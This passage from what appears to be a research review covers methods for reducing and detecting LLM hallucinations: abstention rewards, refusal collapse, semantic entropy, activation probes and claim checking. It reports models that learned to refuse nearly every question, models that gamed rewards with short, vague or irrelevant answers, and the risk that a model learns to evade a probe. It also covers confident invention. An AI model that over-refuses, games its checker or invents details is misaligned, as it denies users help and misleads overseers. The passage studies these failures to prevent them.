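- If no answer is right, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1.

In the first stage of training, some questions use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which keeps the model attempting answers. In the second stage, all questions use the switching reward.

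Training with KARL on NaturalQuestions, a standard set of factual questions, raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of right answers from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its share of wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7%. TruthRL's fixed reward gave 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong in the same test. Which result is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of *λ* for each wrong answer, KARL scores 42.7 − 16.7*λ* and the fixed reward scores 34.9 − 11.5*λ*, so KARL leads only while *λ* is below 1.5, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60%. At a threshold of 75%, the fixed reward does better. On the three other datasets, KARL leads until the penalty reaches about 2.8 to 9, depending on the dataset.

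KARL sets a low bar for deciding that a model can answer a question. If a group of eight answers includes at least one right answer, KARL penalizes abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. A question the model gets right only one time in ten will meet that bar 57% of the time, even though the model usually gets it wrong.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, work with search agents, which look things up in several steps before answering. In their method, AWA-RL, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward for abstaining starts from

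1 − *p*<sup>*γ*</sup>,

where *p* is the model's success rate on that question before the abstention training, with a floor of 0.05, and *γ* is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Take a question that the model gets right 20% of the time. With *γ* = 1, abstaining earns 0.8. With *γ* = 0.2, it earns about 0.28, barely more than the 0.2 that an attempt earns on average. Lowering *γ* in this way moves the break-even success rate from 50% to about 25%. During training, a correction lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions and raises it if the model abstains less.

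Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 worked searches by a stronger model, then on 5,000 questions with access to a Wikipedia search. With *γ* = 0.2, the model answered 52.9% of questions correctly and 27.9% incorrectly, compared with 55.2% and 43.6% when it got no reward for abstaining. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2, which doesn't adjust for difficulty, reduced errors about as much, to 27.3%, but left only 48.8% of answers correct. Zhang and colleagues also warn that basing the reward on past success may be unfair, because models tend to know less about minority cultures and less common languages and so may learn to refuse more questions on those subjects.

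### Checking a whole answer against retrieved evidence

All of these rewards need a known right answer, which a request for a biography or a long explanation doesn't have. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a binary retrieval-augmented reward instead:

*r* = 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents, and *r* = 0 otherwise.

The training prompts are real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, filtered to those that call for checkable facts. Each prompt is stored with up to ten web pages. During training, search software picks the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. A single contradiction, such as one wrong date in an otherwise accurate page, gives the answer a score of 0. An answer of "I don't know"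 scores 1 because it contradicts nothing.

After training, the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions. When Chen and colleagues told it to make its best guess every time, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the training had made it answer more selectively without reducing its knowledge.

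Under the threshold rule, this reward should make the model abstain every time, because an abstention always scores 1 and an answer scores 1 only if it passes the check. The KL penalty keeps the model answering by holding it near its original behaviour.

The table shows results for the main methods before and after training, as percentages of questions. The rows use different questions, so they show each method's trade-off but can't be used to rank the methods. For AWA-RL, the "before" figures come from the same training without a reward for abstaining.

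| Method, model and test | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, Llama-3.1-8B, four datasets from memory | 32.1 → 19.9 | 14.8 → 46.6 | 53.1 → 33.5 |
| TruthRL, Llama-3.1-8B, the same datasets | 32.1 → 31.0 | 14.8 → 48.5 | 53.1 → 20.5 |
| KARL, Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 → 42.7 | 6.0 → 40.6 | 55.3 → 16.7 |
| AWA-RL, Qwen2.5-7B, three datasets with search | 55.2 → 52.9 | 1.2 → 19.2 | 43.6 → 27.9 |
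| Binary retrieval-augmented reward, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | about 20 → 18 | about 8 → 55 | 71.2 → 26.8 |

### How models end up refusing everything

In the most extreme failure, a model stops answering altogether. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions, where a right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1. Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, abstained on 7% of the questions when abstaining scored −0.25, on 78% when it scored 0, and on all of them when it scored +0.3. At +0.3, a model should still answer whenever it is more than 65% sure. Qwen3-4B did better at the same reward, abstaining on 41% of the questions and getting 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong. Sampling error can't explain Granite's jump from 7% to 100%, even though the test had only about 100 questions.

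Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing with a far smaller incentive. When they trained a search agent without first showing it worked examples of searches, a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining led it to refuse 99.9% of the time. To maximize expected reward, such an agent should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 5%, and without the abstention reward it was right 49.3% of the time.

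Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions score higher in these groups, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on all questions, including those it could have learned to answer. Once a group consists entirely of abstentions, all its rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

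One might expect the KL penalty to pull the model back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that it can fail at exactly this point. Let *s* be the probability that the model answers, and write it as *s* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*v*</sup>), where *v* is a number that training moves up or down. The push on *v* is

*s*(1 − *s*) × [average score from answering − *β*(*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub>)],

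where *v*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value and *β* the strength of the KL penalty. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second is the pull towards the original behaviour. Both are multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*), so as *s* approaches zero they vanish together and almost nothing moves the model out of its silence.

Collapse of this kind needs two further conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, and some shared internal mechanism must influence whether the model answers both easy and hard questions, so that discouraging answers to hard ones also discourages answers to easy ones. Suppose the model gets half of its training questions right 95% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 3. On average, answering earns 0.8 points on each easy question and loses 2.6 on each hard one. Training therefore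 pushes the model towards silence overall, and it stops answering the easy questions too. As it does, the average reward rises from −0.9 to 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of questions built to meet these conditions. On 500 questions the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more, and then began answering again.

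When a model almost always abstains, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a group of *G* outputs contains one answer and the rest are abstentions. The answer's advantage is √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should discourage answers below 82% confidence, but here it has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so training favours answers at anything above 50%.

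TruthRL reduced errors without collapsing. Che and colleagues suggest this is because its penalty is already 1, so the division changes nothing, and because answering everything may not have lost points on its training questions. Figures from Wei and colleagues fit the second explanation. On one of their datasets, with documents supplied, a Llama model trained to answer everything was right 50.7% of the time and wrong 49.3%. But when Gao and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, the model abstained on 83.0% of the questions, and its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

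The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, for which it earns

*αY* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term does best on average when *c* equals the true chance of being right. The operator then chooses a threshold after training and withholds whatever falls below it. The weight *α* must be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 averages 0.79, while one that always answers wrongly and reports 0 scores a perfect 1. With *α* = 2 the honest attempt wins, by 1.39 to 1.

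Under this scheme the smaller model would release about 80% of its answers instead of 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a 98% release rate and 94% accuracy, again in a single run. In both cases the confidence came from a probe, so the results don't show that a model can state its confidence reliably in words.

Training can also leave a model that abstains too rarely. Before reinforcement learning, Granite wrote "I don't know" on only 0.03% of its attempts at open-ended mathematics problems. Jha and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone then produced no abstentions, because there were almost none to reward. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data does not always solve this. When Zhang and colleagues made them 30% of the data, an agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of test questions, while one that had first been shown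 worked examples of searches refused 1.8%.

### Short answers, vague answers and faulty checkers

Rewarding a model for avoiding errors also encourages it to say less. When Chen and colleagues weakened the KL penalty to 0.001 in one test, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers that were less likely to contain mistakes. Raising the penalty to 0.003 restored the quality of the answers. Their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this drop in quality, so the safe setting seems to vary from case to case.

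A model can also avoid errors by being vague, which is harder to notice than being brief. Chen and colleagues tried a reward based on VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and measures the share that evidence supports. A model can raise that share by replacing risky details with safe generalities. In the hospital example, it might write that "hospital programmes can affect readmissions" and leave out the fall from 18% to 15%. With this reward, Qwen3-8B drifted towards superficial statements, and its score on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, the score was 53.9. Another variant counted only contradicted claims as errors, and the model produced true but irrelevant statements.

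How well a reward works depends on how accurate its checker is. When Chen and colleagues used a model that judged overall quality, the share of wrong claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. Models that grade answers simply as right or wrong also make mistakes. Pan and colleagues used a Llama-3.1-8B judge that had agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time, and its error rate is much larger than most of the differences between the methods they compared.

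The binary reward can miss invented details because it checks whether the retrieved pages contradict an answer, not whether they support it. If a model writes that Dr Helen Marsh led the hospital programme and no retrieved page names its leader, the answer still gets the full reward. Training could in principle teach a model to prefer details that nobody has written about. The evidence so far is reassuring, since Chen and colleagues' final tests counted unsupported claims as errors and those fell sharply. But the tests covered people and topics with enough written about them to check, which may not be true of an obscure hospital programme.

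### Where current models stand

These experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest commercial systems have over a trillion. Tests of frontier models can measure how often they guess, but can't identify which training made the difference. In one such test, AA-Omniscience, the company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions that they must answer from memory. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. A separate "hallucination rate" measures how often a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, among the questions it didn't get right.

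Together, the figures show what each model did with the questions it couldn't answer. On a leaderboard from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20. The model must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and left about 6% unanswered. Its hallucination rate was 86%, because it gave wrong answers to about 37 of every 43 questions it didn't get right.

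Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led with 33, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a subsequent Artificial Analysis board with 44. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the newest board with 67. Part of the last jump may come from changes to the questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and corrected faulty ones.

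Much of the gain appears to come from broader knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right at its highest setting, which implies about 12% wrong and 9% unanswered. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, got 67% right with an index of 43, which implies about 24% wrong and 9% unanswered. If the two boards are roughly comparable, the newer model makes half as many errors but abstains no more often. It still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

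Other models differ far more in restraint than in knowledge. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists hallucination rates from June 2026 of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. The blog attributes the differences to size, but it puts GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the same estimated range of one to two trillion parameters, so size can't explain the gap between those two. A low rate is not enough to recommend a model, because a model that constantly refuses to answer also has a low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the leaderboard that GPT-6 Astra led.

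The index also penalizes errors fairly lightly. At its penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores well above a system that never answers, which would score 0. At the penalty of 9 that goes with a 90% threshold, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than never answering. Fable 5.2 might withhold more if the question stated that penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, but the index does not test this.

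## Reading invention from the model's own signals

Training can make a model guess less often, but it doesn't show which details in a given answer are guesses. Some detectors look for signs of guessing in the model's activations as it writes, or in how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. These detectors work without a search engine or a source, and the fastest can flag a name while the model is still writing it.

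### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for that token. A single activation rarely means anything by itself. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing.

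Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model knows an entity. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by

share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it,

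and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. The best features worked for all four types of entity, and the clearest were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan", and another to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

A feature can be active when a model lacks knowledge without affecting what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues tested for an effect using steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma chat model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

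Steering also affected how the model recalls facts. Models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and some parts of it fetch facts about an entity from the tokens of its name. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made those parts give less weight to the name, even when the model knew the entity. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also very strong, about twice the size of the activations it was added to, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the features matter in normal use.

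Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the question in a chat format, it apologised and named no sport. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that chat formatting switches on by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress that default, and the model answers "Basketball".

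Interventions supported most of this account. Turning up the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Turning them down in the Jordan question sometimes made it give a reply such as "Underspecified". But turning up the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong compared with normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

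### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

Recognising a name is different from knowing the fact a user wants. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it couldn't name one with confidence.

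In the Karpathy question, several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Turning the known-answer features down far enough made the model refuse. Apparently, the familiar name had switched off the default refusal even though the model had no knowledge of Karpathy's papers. Similarly, if a famous hospital had run the readmissions programme, the model might recognise the hospital, know nothing about the programme and still name a leader.

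A detector that only measured familiarity would miss the Karpathy error, because both the person and the paper are real. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal tied to whether the answer was right. They set aside the questions that a small Gemma chat model refused, then searched its activations at the end of each remaining question for features that differed between those it answered correctly and those it got wrong. The best feature predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

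### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach needs only the model's answers. When a model has no basis for a detail, random token sampling can produce a different detail each time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations.

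The cheapest way to compare answers is to count words. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* pools the answer being tested with several other answers to the same question and estimates the probability of each word as

(number of times the word appears + 1) / (total words + number of different words).

It then adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. If "Marsh" appears in one answer and the rest have other surnames, "Marsh" gets a low probability and looks suspicious. Whole phrases are harder to compare this way because consistent phrases, such as "fell by three points" and "went from 18% to 15%", can share almost no words.

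Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, compares meanings instead. The model answers the question ten times, and a second model sorts the answers into clusters. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. The uncertainty is then

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where the sum runs over the clusters and *P*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*. The standard version calculates *P*(*c*) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in the cluster and performs about as well, so the method also works on a commercial model that returns only text.

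Suppose a model says who led the hospital programme ten times, naming Marsh in five answers, Patel in three and Jones in two. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. If all ten answers name Marsh, there is one cluster with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten different names would give the maximum for ten answers, about 2.30.

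In 2024 tests across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, but semantic entropy is still a standard baseline for newer detectors.

The clustering can separate answers that are consistent with each other. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The year does not entail the full date, so the method put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer.

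Long answers take more work to check because the model might mention different facts each time. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, had the model answer each question three more times, and measured how far the new answers agreed with the claim. This identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but it takes a lot of computation. With two questions per claim and three answers per question, a biography of 30 claims would need 180 extra answers.

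### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the training text contains a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it. The entropy is then 0, the same as when the model consistently gives the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that the method catches such errors.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that models consistently answered correctly. They then added an opening, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. In the settings they plotted, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated certain answers from uncertain ones in between 10% and 40% of these errors.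 This held whether they measured certainty by token probability, by the gap between the two likeliest tokens or by semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, from 9% to 43%.

Any threshold that separates the two groups imperfectly will leave some errors above it, so the confident errors might have been noise. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under a second, quite different opening. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the confident errors under the two openings shared 16.7% of their questions when semantic entropy measured certainty. Random groups of errors of the same size shared 2.7%. At least some of the confident errors are therefore systematic.

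Changing the prompt might reveal such an error, though repeating it will not, because these models answered the plain question correctly. Farquhar and colleagues had suggested extending their method by rephrasing questions.

### Using the probability of each token

A model already computes a probability for every token it writes, so an obvious way to detect invented names is to flag those made up of unlikely tokens. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* using HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, which they call entities although many are ordinary words, and labelled 15% of them as hallucinated. For example, in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is correct but the place is wrong.

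With Llama 3 8B supplying the probabilities, a score based on token probability alone had an AUC of 0.57, little better than guessing. The best of the five scores, Focus, reached 0.78. It considers only keywords, corrects for how common each word is, and treats a token as more suspect when the model attends to earlier suspect tokens. At its best setting, Focus found 66% of the false units, but only 38% of the units it flagged were false.

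A token can have a low probability because the model is uncertain about a fact or because the text could continue in several ways. A biography could correctly continue with a birthplace, a school or a first job, so each may start with a low-probability token even if the model would state all three correctly. Yeh and colleagues found that some uncertainty scores were often high for names and other informative words. Errors also became more common towards the end of a sentence, from 9% of the first six words to 36% of the last six.

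A weakness of the test is that ChatGPT wrote the biographies but other models supplied the probabilities. The scores therefore measure how unlikely Llama was to generate ChatGPT's text, and ChatGPT's own probabilities might have been more informative.

### Training a probe on entities

Obeso and colleagues used labelled examples to train probes to recognise false entities. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts for factual information, and added about ten times as many in a new set, LongFact++. The new prompts cover specialised topics, famous people, citations and landmark court cases. In each request, they also told the model to include as many names, dates, numbers and other specifics as possible, which gave it many chances to invent details.

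Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web, and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". A human who checked 50 spans agreed with 84% of the labels. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. Claude had also missed about a fifth of the errors planted in the test described earlier.

In training the probe, Obeso and colleagues counted details labeled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so it learns to flag some true details that a search could not confirm. This is reasonable for a rule against unsupported details, but it could make a model refuse too often on obscure subjects.

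For each token *i*, the probe calculates

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *σ*(**w** · **h**<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*),

where **h**<sub>*i*</sub> is the token's list of activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, **w** and *b* are learned weights, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. If the tokens of "Dr Helen Marsh" score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the name scores 0.9.

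The labels apply to whole spans, but often only part of a span is wrong. In "born in 2002", only the final token, "02", may be wrong. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. The usual training loss for a false token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the token's score, so treating all four as false gives a total loss of about 8.4, nearly all of it from the three correct tokens. A span-max loss uses only the highest score and gives −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. For a correct span, the loss is −ln(1 − the highest score), which is small only if every token scores low.

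Obeso and colleagues combined the two:

(1 − *ω*) × (weighted sum of the token losses) + *ω* × (sum of the span-max losses).

*ω* rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token, which keeps training stable, and later concentrates on the tokens that reveal the error. Tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens, because the others are so numerous that they would otherwise dominate.

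This simple version is called a linear probe. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers, to make the activations more useful to the probe. The table compares both with semantic entropy on Llama-3.3-70B. The last column gives the LoRA probe's recall when it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy (AUC) | Linear probe (AUC) | LoRA probe (AUC) | LoRA probe's recall |
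|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH, mathematical reasoning | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The training data contained no HealthBench or MATH questions, so the probes had learned something more general than the style of the training prompts. Their success on MATH is especially surprising because most errors there are not false entities. Long answers remain difficult, and at a false positive rate of 10%, the LoRA probe misses more than a quarter of the false entities in LongFact.

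Probes have less of an advantage over uncertainty measures on short answers. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.92, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities had 0.94. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier found that a simple probe scored 0.69, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. They trained it on 400 questions per dataset, with one label for each whole answer, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers with labels on individual entities. This difference in training data may explain much of the disagreement. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap.

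Probes can also fail on unfamiliar tests. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, tried 130 probe designs and found that the best ones did not carry over reliably between three benchmarks. Some probes labelled up to 96% of the text correctly but still located the false passages imprecisely, probably because so little of the text was false. For example, if 4% of the text is false, a detector that flags nothing labels 96% of it correctly.

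### Whose uncertainty does a probe measure?

A probe can detect an error without access to the process that produced it, so it doesn't need to detect that the writing model is guessing. Obeso and colleagues attached each probe to one model and had that model read answers written by another. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own answers.

A probe seems to respond largely to whether a detail is credible to the model reading the text. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text includes correct facts that a smaller model reading it hasn't learned. A true name may then be as unfamiliar to the smaller model as an invented one.

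Commercial developers rarely give outsiders access to their models' activations, but a customer could check a commercial model's answer by running it through an open model with a probe attached. That requires processing the text a second time, and the open model may have learned less than the commercial one.

### Stopping an answer partway through

A probe can run while the model writes, so a system can stop the answer before a false detail is complete. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA's short factual questions. If any token scored above a set threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention.

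Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but cutting errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Of 1,000 questions, the model would have answered fewer than 240 correctly without the probe, and fewer than about 120 after such a cut. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for users who expect both helpfulness and accuracy. SimpleQA is also a harsh test, because its questions are so hard that the model was probably unsure of many answers it got right.

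The LoRA adapters can also change how the model writes. A KL penalty, like the one used in training models to abstain, limits this change. With a moderate penalty, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B kept an AUC of 0.89, and the model did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and answer quality. A linear probe avoids the problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

### What entity probes miss

Many factual errors, like the one about Karpathy, are false claims about how real things are related. Obeso and colleagues let their labeller mark longer phrases when it couldn't trace an error to a single entity. This catches some of these errors but makes it less clear what the probe is supposed to detect.

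Labelling errors limit the probes' accuracy and make it harder to measure. The same Claude-based system labelled the training answers and the long test answers, so the AUC on long text partly measures agreement with that system. If the system tends to mark correct but obscure court cases as unsupported, a probe can score higher by learning the same mistake.

The labels also mark whether a statement is true of the world, not whether it agrees with a supplied text. Distorting a source may produce different internal signals from getting a fact about the world wrong. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of attention a model gives to earlier text helped identify unfaithful summaries, but not false answers to factual questions.

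### Faster probes, and the limits of steering

Work in 2026 suggests that simple probes capture most of the available signal. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks in 12 combinations of model and dataset, using models compressed to save memory. Their AUCs never differed by more than 0.01. The best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367, with a median gap of 0.453. An AUC can't exceed 1, so in at least half of the comparisons the best sampling method scored no more than about 0.55, barely above guessing. Semantic entropy did much better in 2024, so the test itself probably explains part of the gap.

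Probes are also far faster than sampling. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), writing an answer took about 4.3 seconds, while running a probe took 1 to 7 milliseconds. Writing the ten answers needed for semantic entropy one after another would take about 43 seconds.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) includes a setting in which the probe runs before the model writes anything, so a system could search the web or abstain without first generating a bad answer. But at that point the probe can only estimate the risk for the question as a whole and can't identify which detail will be wrong.

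*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect a model's errors but that steering along the same signal didn't correct them. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which steering changed whether the model gave an answer, making it refuse or invent. Steering along a signal for doubt may stop the model from answering, but the signal doesn't contain the fact needed to correct the answer.

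### Using probes as training rewards

A probe's score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where needing little compute is a large advantage. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried this with Google's Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds the entities in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags an entity, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained on the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, score the retractions and corrections.

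The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it chose the best of 32 attempted repairs for each flagged detail. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model inventing less, 13 from repairing false details, and 35 from inserting the repairs while the model was still writing, which made it write the rest of the answer more carefully. Much of the benefit did not require the new training, since the original model with the same detector and inserted repairs reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

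Detection was still the main bottleneck. Of the details the final system flagged, 85% were false, but it found only 56% of the false details. Out of 100 false details, it would miss 44, correct about 12, retract about 20 and handle the other 24 badly. Prasad and colleagues also used Gemini with the same kind of prompts both to label the training data and to measure the results, although they checked some of its judgements by hand.

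Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini with web search. The trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims.

A model trained against a probe that reads its activations could learn to evade the probe by changing those activations while still inventing details. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses a frozen detector, combining its estimate of risk with a reward for matching the reference answer.

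When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the model in training can influence the probe only through the words it writes. It could still learn to word claims so that the probe rates them as true even though a web search would refute them. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this after 360 training steps, but they think it could appear with longer training.

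## Checking names, claims and citations against outside records

A model's internal signals can mark "Dr Helen Marsh" as doubtful, but a checker has to look outside the model to establish whether she exists. To check a general statement, such as who led a hospital programme, the checker searches the web or an encyclopedia and judges what it finds. Published papers, court cases and software packages are easier to check because they are listed in registries.

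### Splitting an answer into claims

Long answers often mix true and false statements in a single sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's biographies at the time contained 4.4 facts per sentence on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. They therefore graded each fact separately and calculated

precision = number of supported claims / total number of claims.

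A model's FActScore is its average precision over the answers it attempts. Min and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia. A later method called SAFE used Google searches so that it could cover more than biographies, as Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, explain. Most checkers since then have followed some version of the same procedure:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself.
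3. Search for evidence, often using the claim as the query.
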